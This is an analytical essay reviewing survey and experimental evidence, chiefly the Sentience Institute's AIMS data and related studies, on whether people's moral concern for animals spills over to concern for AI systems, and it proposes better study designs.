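People can also care about animals because they value living nature. Suppose two volunteers at a wetland reserve, Joan and Karl, agree that animals matter morally. Joan is there because she can't bear to see birds suffer. Karl loves the whole marsh, including the reeds and mosses, and would support shooting some of the geese if they were destroying the plants. If scientists announced that a machine could suffer, Joan would have a reason to care about it, but Karl would not, because the machine isn't alive and belongs to no ecosystem. He might resent it for the water and electricity it uses.

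If a survey includes many people like Karl, concern for animals will be a poor predictor of concern for AI, even if everyone like Joan is completely consistent. Questions about animals in general can't distinguish people like Karl from people like Joan, so it would be better to ask people to choose between sparing some farmed hens a painful life and saving a rare moss from extinction. If the argument from sentience is right, people who choose the hens should show more concern for AIs that they believe can feel.

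AIMS offers a rough test of whether valuing nature generally makes people reject machines, because it asked about the environment as well as animals. A marsh is not sentient, so people who think the environment itself deserves moral concern presumably have a reason other than sentience. If valuing nature made people reject machines, those most concerned about the environment should have shown less concern for AI, but they showed more. This counts against a strong conflict between the two attitudes, though the result has other possible explanations, which also apply to what AIMS found about animals.

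### Animals and AIs in the AIMS survey

The 2021 wave of AIMS measured concern for animals and for AIs in the same 1,232 people. It measured concern for animals with two statements, "Animals deserve to be included in the moral circle" and another that animal welfare is one of the world's most important social issues. The survey used matching statements for AIs and for the environment.

Pauketat and colleagues found that all of their measures of moral consideration correlated positively, so people who cared more about animals also tended to care more about AIs. Being vegan also predicted more moral consideration of AIs in regressions that controlled for other background characteristics. The researchers describe spillover from animals to AIs as a possibility that needs more research.

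The design may have made the association look stronger than it is, because a habit of agreeing with statements would raise scores for animals, AIs and the environment alike. Question order may also have contributed. Respondents answered the questions about AIs first, and those who had just said that robots belong in the moral circle may have felt inconsistent denying the same to dogs.

The way the researchers scored missing opinions probably had the opposite effect. They counted having no opinion as the midpoint of the scale, and respondents had no opinion much more often about AIs than about animals. A devoted animal advocate who had never thought about AIs would therefore have received a middling score for concern about them. If there were many such people, the association could become stronger as they form opinions.

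Respondents also ranked animals and the environment far above AIs. Which of the three they were judging explained about 24% of the variance in whether they thought it belonged in the moral circle, and about 34% in how important they considered its welfare. The Sentience Institute's report on the 2023 wave gives similar figures (25% and 29%). A large difference in average ratings is compatible with any correlation between people's ratings of animals and of AIs. If everyone rated animals exactly three points higher than AIs, the two ratings would correlate perfectly.

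Pauketat and colleagues have published the AIMS data, so other researchers could test the argument from sentience more directly. If the argument is right, concern for animals should predict concern for AIs best among people who think AIs could be sentient, and hardly at all among people who think they couldn't be. If the association is about equally strong in both groups, a habit of agreeing with survey statements, or general compassion, would explain it better. Researchers could also check whether concern for animals still predicts concern for AIs among people who care equally about the environment. This would remove much of the effect of a habit of agreeing, since people with that habit would also agree with the statements about the environment.

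### Diet and donations

The 2022 survey recorded whether participants ate meat or restricted animal products. Diet was the strongest predictor of how much of their bonus they donated, which is unsurprising because most of the money went to animal charities.

Diet did not significantly predict any of the three main outcomes. People with restricted diets saw slightly more mind in future AIs than meat-eaters did (β = .08), had slightly broader moral circles (β = .07) and were slightly less inclined to exclude AIs from considerations of fairness (β = −.04). These coefficients come from the step that controlled only for background characteristics, so predictors that were added later, such as substratism, can't have hidden an effect of diet.

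All three differences are in the direction we would expect if concern for animals carried over to machines, and the survey could easily have missed a real effect. The published coefficients imply that only about 45 of the 283 participants had a restricted diet. On the seven-point measure of exclusion, these participants scored 0.18 points lower than meat-eaters, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 points lower (about 0.4 standard deviations) to 0.32 points higher.

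Diet is also a crude measure of concern for animals. People avoid meat for health, religious or climate reasons, and many people who worry about animals still eat meat. Grouping together everyone with any dietary restriction may have weakened a difference that appeared in AIMS, where Pauketat and colleagues looked specifically at vegans.

Most of the AIMS questions were about AIs that can feel, while the 2022 survey asked about robots and AIs in general. If vegans care about animals because animals are sentient, we would expect them to stand out only when the machines are sentient too. The results fit this argument from sentience, but they also fit the simpler explanation that AIMS had over four times as many participants and so could detect smaller effects.

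Pauketat and Anthis found that people who donated more were slightly more likely to value the feelings of future AIs (a correlation of .12), support AI rights policies (.13) and include AIs in considerations of fairness (.15). Because most donations went to animals, the researchers suggest that concern may generalize from animals to AIs, or the other way around. However, each correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variance or less. The correlations may also reflect general generosity rather than concern for animals in particular, since generous people may give more to any charity and favor kindness to anything they are asked about.

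### Chickens, apple trees and robots

In the factor analysis of the 2022 survey, concern for chimpanzees and chickens grouped with concern for neighbors and refugees, while concern for robots and AIs grouped with concern for apple trees. The table shows how strongly some of the entities were related to each factor. The researchers counted an entity as belonging to a factor if its value was .35 or more.

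| Entity | Comfortable expansion | Novel expansion | Practical consideration of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee | .68 | .00 | .02 |
| Chimpanzee | .57 | .26 | .09 |
| Chicken | .49 | .28 | .02 |
| Coral reef | .27 | .29 | .04 |
| Apple tree | .28 | .46 | −.06 |
| Robot | .13 | .35 | .37 |
| AI | .16 | .37 | .39 |

Beliefs about sentience can explain why concern for a chicken seems to have more in common with concern for a refugee than with concern for a robot, so this pattern doesn't necessarily count against carry-over. Nearly everyone believes that refugees, chimpanzees and chickens can feel, and few people believe this of apple trees or today's robots. People who care only about sentient beings would leave both the tree and the robot outside their moral circles. Those who include the tree must have another reason, which may also apply to the robot. On this explanation, concern for robots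 would become more like concern for chickens if people came to believe that robots feel.

The grouping fits less well with the idea that people mainly value living nature. If they did, we would expect the apple tree to group with the chicken, and the robot to stand apart from both.

The factors may also be unrelated to people's reasons. In a factor analysis, questions that nearly everyone answers the same way tend to group together, as do questions that only a few people endorse. Apple trees and robots may be grouped together only because most participants had little moral concern for either. The division between the factors isn't sharp either, since chimpanzees and chickens were also weakly related to the factor that contains robots.

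### What a correlation of .30 means

The total score for the breadth of a person's moral circle correlated with the seven other measures of moral consideration, all of which concerned AIs, at between .08 and .30 in absolute value. The correlation was weakest for perceived mind in current AIs and strongest for support for AI rights policies.

Suppose that concern for animals and concern for AI correlate at .30. If both have the usual bell-shaped distribution, the share of people above the median in concern for animals who are also above the median in concern for AI is

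1/2 + arcsin(.30)/π = .597

or about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. So if we picked 100 people from the half of the population that cares more about animals, about 60 would be in the half that cares more about AI, and 40 would not. At a correlation of .08, the figure would be 53%. For three-quarters of them to be in the upper half for AI, the correlation would have to be about .71.

A correlation of .30 would help predict the average views of large groups, but not what a particular animal lover thinks of robots. An organization looking for supporters of AI welfare would do somewhat better contacting donors to animal charities than people chosen at random, though many of the donors would not be interested.

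The true correlation between concern for animals and concern for AI could be lower or higher than the 2022 figures, because only two of the 12 entities in the moral circle score are animals. Two others are machines, and these items raise the score's correlation with other measures of concern for AI because they partly measure the same thing. For example, suppose the robot and AI items, added together, have a standard deviation of 1.5 and correlate at .55 with support for AI rights policies. The total score has a standard deviation of 4.8, so these two items would contribute .55 × 1.5 / 4.8, or about .17, of the .30 correlation, and the other ten would contribute .13. But six of those ten are humans, and concern for them may vary for reasons that have little to do with animals or AI, so a scale of concern for animals alone might correlate more strongly with concern for AI.

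### Moral spillover

Psychologists call the transfer of moral attitudes or behavior from one setting to another "moral spillover." In a review for the Sentience Institute, Manoli and Pauketat distinguish three forms, following earlier work by Nilsson and colleagues. One behavior may lead to another, as when people who save water start saving electricity. An attitude may spread to a new context, such as from animals to AIs. A behavior may also become more frequent over time, as in one study that found people bought eco-friendly products and did similar things more often a year after they began.

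The review's main example of spillover from animals to machines is a 2016 study by Chernyak and Gary, which found that five- and seven-year-olds with a dog at home treated a robot dog better than those without a pet dog did. Manoli and Pauketat suggest that spillover to AIs may sometimes happen automatically, as part of people's social relationships.

The result is suggestive, but the study did not assign dogs to children at random. Parents who keep a dog may also teach their children to be gentle with everything, or gentle children may be more likely to get a dog. Children with dogs may also have handled the robot well out of habit, because it was shaped like a dog. None of these explanations requires the children to believe that the robot can feel. Researchers could test the role of resemblance by adding a robot that whimpers when someone hits it but looks like a lamp. If children with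 dogs treated that robot better too, resemblance to a dog couldn't be the explanation. Manoli and Pauketat themselves doubt that concern for a dog would extend to a language model with no body.

Another reason for caution is that what looks like spillover from animals to machines could come from a more general attitude, such as compassion, that people already had. A 2020 study by Henn and colleagues, which Manoli and Pauketat describe, concluded that existing attitudes drove the spillover between environmental behaviors such as saving electricity and saving water. People who already cared about the environment were more likely to do both.

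The evidence is better for spillover among machines and from machines to humans. In several experiments, friendly contact with one robot improved people's attitudes to robots in general, and even imagining such contact had this effect. In another, people who interacted with a helpful robot later gave more to other humans than people who had met a less helpful one. These experiments show that the treatment of one kind of being can affect the treatment of another, at least for a short time, but they did not test whether concern spreads from animals to machines.

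### Imagining the life of a pig or a digital worker

Testing whether concern for animals leads to concern for AI requires increasing people's concern for animals and then measuring whether their concern for AI also rises. This may be difficult. In the first of two experiments by Ladak and colleagues, 271 Americans read an article about a farmed pig's crowded life and its slaughter. Some were told to imagine how the pig felt, others were told to stay objective, and a third group received neither instruction. On a scale from 1 to 7, moral concern for farmed pigs averaged 5.1, 4.9 and 4.7 respectively, and these differences were not statistically significant.

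The second experiment used the same design with 273 new participants. They read about a digital copy of a human brain that worked in a factory under unpleasant conditions until its owners shut it down as obsolete. Concern for such copies averaged about 4.0 in all three groups.

Neither experiment tested whether concern for animals carries over to AIs, because the people who read about the pig did not rate any machines. But similar feelings seem to accompany both kinds of concern. People who felt more compassion and tenderness while reading showed more concern, both for pigs (a correlation of .54) and for digital copies (.61). If some people feel such emotions more readily than others, those who care more about animals would also tend to care more about AI, even if nobody reasoned from one to the other.

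Empathy is probably only part of the explanation. Participants who tried to be objective about the pig felt less empathy than those who imagined its feelings (4.0 compared with 4.7), but they were not significantly less concerned about pigs. Among people who felt equally empathetic and equally close to the pig, those told to be objective showed slightly more concern for farmed animals. Ladak and colleagues suggest that objectivity may have benefits that their model did not capture. For instance, a detached reader may think harder about whether the pig's treatment is justified. Such reasoning would be more likely than sympathy for one pig to lead to a general principle about sentience, although the experiment did not measure how participants reasoned.

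In the second experiment, participants rated their concern for dogs and farmed pigs as well as digital copies. The researchers have made the data public, so others could calculate how strongly the ratings are related, and whether reading about the digital worker from its own perspective made people care more about pigs. Concern might carry over from machines to animals, particularly in someone who first thought seriously about sentience because of a story about a robot.

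### Following the same people over time

AIMS can't show whether people who come to care about animals later come to care about AI, because its researchers exclude anyone who took part in an earlier wave. A better study would follow the same people for several years. The table illustrates possible results with three invented people, who rate their concern for animals and for AI from 1 to 7 each year.

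| Person | Concern for | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | Animals | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| | AI | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Marcus | Animals | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| | AI | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Nadia | Animals | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| | AI | 2 | 5 | 5 |

By the third year, all three have the same scores, so a survey taken only then could not distinguish them. But only Leila's concern for animals rose before her concern for AI. Nadia's concern for AI rose first, and Marcus's concern for both rose at the same time, perhaps because he took a philosophy course that covered them.

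With enough participants, the researchers could test whether a rise in a person's concern for animals, relative to her own average, predicts a rise in her concern for AI the following year. Without the comparison to her own average, people who are always compassionate toward both would make it look as if one attitude led to the other. The researchers should also test the reverse order, and ask each year whether participants think some AIs can feel. If the argument from sentience is right, concern should carry over mainly among those who think so.

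Such a study would need about 780 people who stay until the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .10 between earlier and later changes. It would also need people whose attitudes to animals change, but scores on the Speciesism Scale hardly change over four weeks. So the researchers could recruit people who have just decided to stop eating meat, along with similar people who have not.

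Even then, something else could cause both changes, one after the other. For example, someone interested in moral philosophy might read a book on animals and then one on AI a year later. A stronger design would randomly assign some participants to a course on farmed animals that never mentions machines, then measure everyone's concern for AI a year or more later. If the course made people care more about animals and, later, about AI, that would be good evidence that concern carries over. Manoli and Pauketat found no evidence that any intervention had produced a long-term change in concern for AI.

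### From one movement to another

The claim that a movement for animals could prepare the way for a movement for AI rests mainly on history. Manoli and Pauketat cite a 2017 Sentience Institute report, which found that anti-slavery activists in the 1800s extended their concern to animals and became some of the first animal rights activists.

This shows that activists can move from one cause to another. It is weaker evidence that the first movement made the second possible, since compassionate people might have joined both anyway. A historian could check whether animal protection came earlier in countries where the anti-slavery movement was stronger, though those countries probably also differed in wealth, religion and much else. One successful example is also little evidence of how often this happens. We would need to know how many movements never led to concern for anyone beyond the group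 they set out to help.

A movement may also change what people say without changing what they do. A meta-analysis that Manoli and Pauketat describe found that doing one thing for the environment makes people more likely to intend to do another, but not necessarily to do it. Someone who has campaigned for hens might agree that sentient AIs deserve protection but never vote or give money on their behalf. Manoli and Pauketat suggest that people are more likely to act on intentions that fit their core beliefs, and that it might therefore help if people saw themselves as caring about all sentient beings. This idea comes partly from research finding that people who considered exercise part of their identity were better at carrying out their plans to exercise.

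Some methods of persuasion could make concern for animals less likely to carry over to machines. Making people feel guilty about one way they neglect the environment has made them less likely to help it in other ways, apparently because acting on the guilt relieves it. Nobody had studied this effect with AIs when Manoli and Pauketat wrote their review. If it applies, a campaign that shames people into giving up meat could leave them less willing to take on another cause.

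Animal advocates may also see AI as a competitor for attention and money. A charity could test whether the two causes compete for donations by asking a random half of its donors to support an AI welfare campaign, then comparing how much each half gives to animals over the following year.
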